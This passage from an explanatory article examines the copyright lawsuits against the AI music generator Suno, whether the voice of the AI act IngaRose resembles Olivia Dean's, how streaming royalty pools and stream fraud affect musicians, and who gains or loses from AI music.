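Alsup, who heard the authors' case against Anthropic, called the training "spectacularly" transformative, partly because the chatbot's output did not resemble the books. His reasoning may not apply to Suno, because Universal and Sony say that its songs compete directly with the recordings it learned from. Chhabria's reasoning in the Meta case may help the labels more. According to the law professor Contreras (2026), Chhabria's view is that training on copyrighted work will not be fair use "in most cases". Meta still won, because the authors suing it had not developed the evidence.

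The Ross case is the first AI-training case decided by a U.S. appeals court. Ross Intelligence had used 2,243 short legal summaries from Westlaw, a research service, to train a rival search tool. According to *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026), the court cared less about the model itself than about its purpose. The Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, thinks generative AI companies should worry (Madigan, 2026, *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*).

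But the court distinguished Ross's search tool from generative AI, and *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026) describes the wider question as unsettled. The Massachusetts court hearing the Suno cases is also in a different appeals circuit, so it does not have to follow any of these decisions.

The lyrics case may be a better guide to how judges will treat music. Universal and two other publishers sued Anthropic in 2023, and Judge Eumi Lee heard arguments on fair use in October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Seeks Fair-Use Ruling on Claude's Training With Song Lyrics* (2026). Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says* reports that Lee appeared open to the idea that "mash-up" lyrics from a chatbot could be fair use. Her comment at the hearing was not a ruling, though, and written lyrics compete with songs less directly than a finished recording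 does.

Suno could also lose because of how it obtained the music. Universal and Sony say it bypassed YouTube's technical protection against downloading. Complete Music Update's *Suno unveils upgrade developed with "music industry partners"* (2026) explains that this could undermine the fair use defence, because Alsup did not excuse Anthropic's use of illegal sources. Anthropic later settled that case for $1.5 billion. Suno replies that the record companies cannot claim for this, because any protection it bypassed was YouTube's, not theirs.

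German law has no general fair use rule like the American one, and Suno has already lost a case in Munich. CMS's *GEMA v. Suno* (2026) notes that nobody disputed that Suno had trained its model on six well-known songs and had extracted them from online streams.

### Does the deal with Warner pay musicians?

Warner settled with Suno in November 2025 and agreed to license music for new models, which led to v6. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno launches v6 AI music models* (2026) reports that Suno started sharing revenue with its partners on 9 September, the day v6 launched. By then "Celebrate Me" had been out for more than five months. Warner may have received settlement money earlier, but there is no sign that musicians earned anything directly from this song through the licence.

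The rights holders, not Suno, decide how to distribute their share. Warner says its artists and songwriters will receive part of the revenue from Suno's subscribers (Axios' *Warner Music CEO says "creation-based" revenue for artists and songwriters* (2026)). But in June the American Federation of Musicians, a union, sued Warner and Universal over money from earlier AI settlements (Tech Times' *Musicians Sue Warner and Universal Over AI Settlement Money* (2026)). A licence is therefore better for musicians than no licence, but how much better depends on their contracts with the companies that sign it.

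Consent is another issue. According to CMS's account of the agreement, Warner promised artists "full control" over how their identities and catalogues are used. Yet Suno's product chief, Jack Brody, says Warner worked out which music to hand over for training. The distributor Believe says its own deal covers artists who agree to take part.

Universal and Sony also want to use the Warner agreement as evidence. Suno has argued that no workable market exists for training licences, so its copying could not have deprived anyone of licence fees. According to Complete Music Update's *Universal and Sony must be allowed to see Warner's deal with Suno*, the two companies think the agreement destroys that argument. They have a point that such licences are possible now, but it is less clear that Suno could have bought one covering tens of millions of recordings when it started.

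Brody says v6 contains no data from Universal or Sony. The two companies responded that Suno had found what Campbell (2026), in *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*, calls a "roundabout way" to train it on unlicensed music. Suno says it did use customers' choices between pairs of generated songs. The older models made those songs, so the choices might carry over something from those models, although no court has found that they do.

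Universal prefers the stricter arrangement it has with Udio, whose users can generate music inside the service but cannot download it or release it elsewhere. Under that rule, nobody could have put "Celebrate Me" on iTunes. Suno still allows downloads, with a monthly limit.

### Does the voice copy Olivia Dean?

Natasha Bedingfield's comment that someone had used a lot of Olivia Dean's voice could mean any of three things, which are easy to confuse:

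| What might have happened | Evidence that would show it | Position in U.S. law |
|---|---|---|
| The track contains part of Dean's own recording | The same sounds at the same moments in both recordings | Usually infringes copyright without permission |
| Someone used software to reproduce Dean's voice singing new words | Project files showing her vocals as the source, or a witness | Depends mainly on state laws about identity |
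| The voice shares a style with Dean | A similar resemblance to other soul singers | Generally legal |

No one has pointed to a matching passage or published project files, so a shared style is the most likely explanation. Dean did not invent the relaxed, slightly breathy delivery of modern soul. Suno blocks requests for a known artist, but a user could still describe a similar voice.

Voice-comparison software could help, but it would have to compare the IngaRose vocal with many singers, since a high similarity score for Dean would mean little if a dozen others scored as highly. Listeners could do a similar test by hearing the vocal, then unlabelled clips of ten young soul singers, including Dean, and picking the closest match. About 10% would pick Dean by chance. If 60% picked Dean, the resemblance would be real and fairly specific to Dean, but it still would not show that anyone had cloned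 Dean's voice.

Dean's songs could also have influenced the voice without anyone asking for an imitation. She records for Universal, which has examined Suno's training data. If the list attached to the second lawsuit includes her recordings, that would be good evidence that a Suno model learned from them. It would not show how much they contributed to this vocal, because the model also learned from millions of other recordings.

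U.S. copyright law gives singers little protection against imitation. The right in a sound recording covers only the recorded sounds themselves. Another performer may imitate those sounds but may not copy the tune or lyrics.

Midler helped establish a separate protection for voices. In the 1980s Ford's advertising agency asked her to sing in a car commercial. Her manager refused, so the agency hired one of her former backing singers and told the singer to sound as much like Midler as possible. A federal appeals court ruled in 1988 that a company may not deliberately imitate a famous singer's distinctive voice to sell a product. Tennessee has since passed a law that covers AI imitations of a person's voice.

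The Ford case would help Dean only if someone had set out to imitate her. Ford's agency had approached Midler first and then gave the backing singer clear instructions, so its intention was easy to prove. Dean would have a much weaker case over an accidental resemblance in a song that never uses her name. Isbell's class action could clarify how far Suno itself is responsible for using artists' identities.

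### Whose music is IngaRose borrowing?

Even if the voice copies no particular singer, it belongs to a tradition that Black Americans created. Soul grew out of gospel, blues and rhythm and blues, and the "choke in the voice" that Midler heard is one way soul singers express hardship. AI acts often draw on this tradition. R&B and soul together were the largest category in SIQA's survey, and IngaRose, Eddie Dalton, Xania Monet, Solomon Ray and Sienna Rose all make soul or music close to it.

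Critics see this as a new version of an old injustice. For much of the twentieth century, record companies paid many Black performers badly or not at all, while white performers had hits in styles they had learned from Black musicians. Now a software user can make songs in those styles without hiring a Black singer, and can even generate a picture of one.

The objection is strongest on money. Fees from training licences go to whoever owns the recordings, which for older soul music is often a record company rather than the singer or the singer's family. An act that invents a life of suffering to go with the voice also misleads listeners about whose experience they are hearing.

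This argument does not apply equally to everyone who makes this music, though. People have always been free to write in a style they did not invent, and many Black musicians use AI tools themselves. Soul also has a long history outside the United States. Two of the three favourite singers listed in IngaRose's profile, Adele and Duffy, are white and British. If Ingrid exists and wrote about her own life, she is doing what soul songwriters have always done, but with an artificial singer. Nothing reliable is known about her background, so the argument is better directed at how the industry shares its money than at her.

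### How do streaming services divide the money?

Most services do not pay a fixed price per play. They put a share of their income from subscriptions and advertising into a pool and divide it according to each recording's share of all plays:

payment = pool × (plays of the song ÷ all plays)

Suppose a small service has $10,000 to share out in a month and its customers play 2.5 million songs. Each play then earns 0.4 cents, and a singer with 50,000 plays gets $200. Now suppose AI songs get 50,000 plays. Their effect depends on whether people play them in addition to human songs or instead of them, and on whether the service pays for them at all:

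| Situation | Plays that share the pool | The singer's plays | The singer gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI songs | 2,500,000 | 50,000 | $200.00 |
| AI plays are extra | 2,550,000 | 50,000 | $196.08 |
| AI plays replace 2% of everyone's plays | 2,500,000 | 49,000 | $196.00 |
| AI plays replace 2%, but the service does not pay for them | 2,450,000 | 49,000 | $200.00 |

The singer loses about 2% in either of the middle cases and nothing in the last one. If AI music brought in new subscribers, the pool would grow and the loss would be smaller.

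This arithmetic has become part of the Massachusetts lawsuit. Suno argues that the big record companies' contracts with streaming services keep AI songs out of the pool and guarantee the companies minimum payments, so AI songs cannot reduce what the companies earn. Apple has undercut this argument by saying it does not currently exclude AI music from its pool, according to *Apple fights Suno deposition demand ahead of December 1 hearing* (Boles, 2026). Suno wants an Apple witness to answer questions about its licensing talks with Universal and Sony, and Apple is resisting.

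Guaranteed minimums would also help some musicians more than others, because a company as large as Universal can demand one, while a singer who uploads songs through a cheap distributor usually can't. If AI songs take a growing share of the pool, independent musicians could lose income before the big companies do.

### How much could "Celebrate Me" have earned?

The song had more than 23 million Spotify streams by late August. Trade estimates usually put Spotify's payments to the owner of a recording at about 0.3 to 0.5 cents a play, although the rate varies by country and type of subscription:

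23,000,000 × $0.003 = $69,000

23,000,000 × $0.005 = $115,000

The distributor and the label may have taken a share of this money. The estimate leaves out download sales, other streaming services and separate royalties for the songwriter.

In the worst case, every one of those plays replaced a play of a human song, and other musicians lost $115,000, the higher estimate. Spotify says it paid the music industry about $10 billion in 2024, which is about 87,000 times as much. If the loss were spread in proportion to earnings, someone who earned $10,000 a year from Spotify would have lost about 12 cents.

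Soul singers would probably have lost more than heavy metal bands, since they compete with "Celebrate Me" for the same listeners. But even if the whole loss had fallen on 1,000 soul singers, each would have lost $115. Many of the plays presumably did not replace plays of other songs, because people play more music when they find a song they like.

A singer who missed out on first place on iTunes or a spot in a popular playlist could have lost more than these averages suggest. That loss would be hard to trace, because without the AI song, another human musician's song might have taken the place.

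### How much of the listening to AI music is fake?

Fraudsters can upload AI songs, have automated accounts play them and collect the royalties. This is called stream manipulation, and it takes money from the royalty pool for songs nobody listened to. AI generators make it easier by supplying many songs cheaply. A million plays spread evenly across 10,000 songs is only a hundred plays each, which is much harder to notice than a million plays of one unknown song.

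U.S. prosecutors described such a scheme in 2024, when they charged a North Carolina musician with using hundreds of thousands of AI songs to collect more than $10 million in royalties. They said he had once estimated that his accounts could play songs 661,440 times a day. At half a cent a play, that would bring in about $3,300 a day, or $1.2 million a year.

In November 2025, Deezer estimated that up to 70% of plays of AI songs on its service were fraudulent. A figure of up to 85% for the whole of 2025 is also circulating. Jack Righteous' *AI Creator News Roundup*, citing Reuters, says Deezer removed "up to 85% of fraudulent AI-generated streams" from its royalty pool. This could mean Deezer caught up to 85% of the fraudulent plays, but the earlier estimate suggests that up to 85% of plays of AI songs were fraudulent.

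If so, the genuine audience for AI music on Deezer is tiny. AI songs account for 1–3% of its streams. With 2% as a middle value:

2% × 15% = 0.3% genuine plays

2% × 85% = 1.7% fraudulent plays

By this estimate, if a service paid for both fake and real plays, the fake ones would take more than five times as much from other musicians. Deezer does not pay for plays it identifies as fraudulent, but a service with weaker detection might pay for some. Nobody has shown that IngaRose's plays were fake, and averages dominated by mass uploaders are a poor basis for judging the act.

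### Have musicians' earnings fallen?

There is little direct evidence. Musicians' incomes vary widely from year to year and depend on touring, teaching and much else, so the effect of AI is hard to isolate. The available streaming figures suggest the effect is still small. Apple says wholly AI-generated songs get less than 0.5% of listening. Universal executive Michael Nash told investors in March that the company saw no sign of AI music materially reducing its revenue, according to Boles.

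Nash had reason to reassure investors, and Universal's lawyers have reason to tell a court that the harm is serious, but both could be right. A loss too small to show in the accounts of the world's largest music company could matter a great deal to a few hundred musicians, and the harm argued in court can include a future threat to the market.

Claims about lost income often come from forecasts. The best known is from CISAC, an international body for societies that collect royalties for creators. In December 2024 it predicted that AI would put 24% of music creators' revenue at risk by 2028. It expected AI music to take about 20% of streaming revenue and 60% of the revenue of music libraries, which supply ready-made tracks for videos and advertisements.

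To reach that 20%, listening to AI music would have to grow at least sixfold from the top of Deezer's range, and about fortyfold from Apple's figure, in the roughly two years after the end of 2026. That is possible, since the software is improving quickly and songs like "Did You Dream of Being an Adult?" show that an AI ballad can attract a mass audience. But CISAC represents people who want payment from AI companies, and its numbers are a prediction of what could happen, not a measurement of musicians' losses.

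The prediction about music libraries is more plausible. A café owner or video maker who needs two minutes of gentle piano often doesn't care who wrote it, and Suno is cheaper than a composer. The lost commissions would not show up on any chart. A composer would get less work, and might never know whether a client had chosen AI, another composer or no music.

"Celebrate Me" may have taken a small job from a human musician. Songwriters traditionally pay singers and musicians to record demos, which they use to interest better-known performers, and IngaRose's recordings seem to serve the same purpose. If Ingrid would otherwise have hired a singer, that singer lost a fee. But if she couldn't have afforded one, the song would probably never have existed, and nobody lost any work.

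The lawsuits may produce better evidence. Apple has given both sides a spreadsheet of songs it identified as made with Suno, with play counts for each. Suno and Udio are also seeking each label's streaming figures since 2021 from the organisation that collects songwriters' streaming royalties in the United States. Economists could use such data to test whether musicians lost plays when similar AI songs became popular, but much of it may remain confidential.

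### Which musicians gain?

AI lets some people release music they could not make without it. In June, *The AI Music Briefing #5* (Wieduwilt, 2026) described a London musician who could no longer play the guitar because of Parkinson's disease and finished an album with Suno and Udio. The software replaced his own playing rather than that of a guitarist he would otherwise have hired.

Songwriters who don't sing have also benefited, including Telisha Jones, the poet behind Xania Monet. If IngaRose's profiles are accurate, Ingrid has found more than a million monthly listeners for songs that might otherwise have gone unheard. If a singer accepted her invitation to record one of them and had a hit, Suno would have helped that singer earn money.

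Such successes are rare, because few of the tens of thousands of AI songs uploaded each day can find an audience. Songwriters who use AI also have less control over what they make, and may own only the lyrics. Under Suno's terms, paying subscribers get whatever rights the company has in a song, but the company does not promise that any copyright exists. The terms also provide that other rights holders may be entitled to some of the money when a song appears on outside services, so a songwriter with a similar hit could have to share the income with the record companies whose music trained the model.
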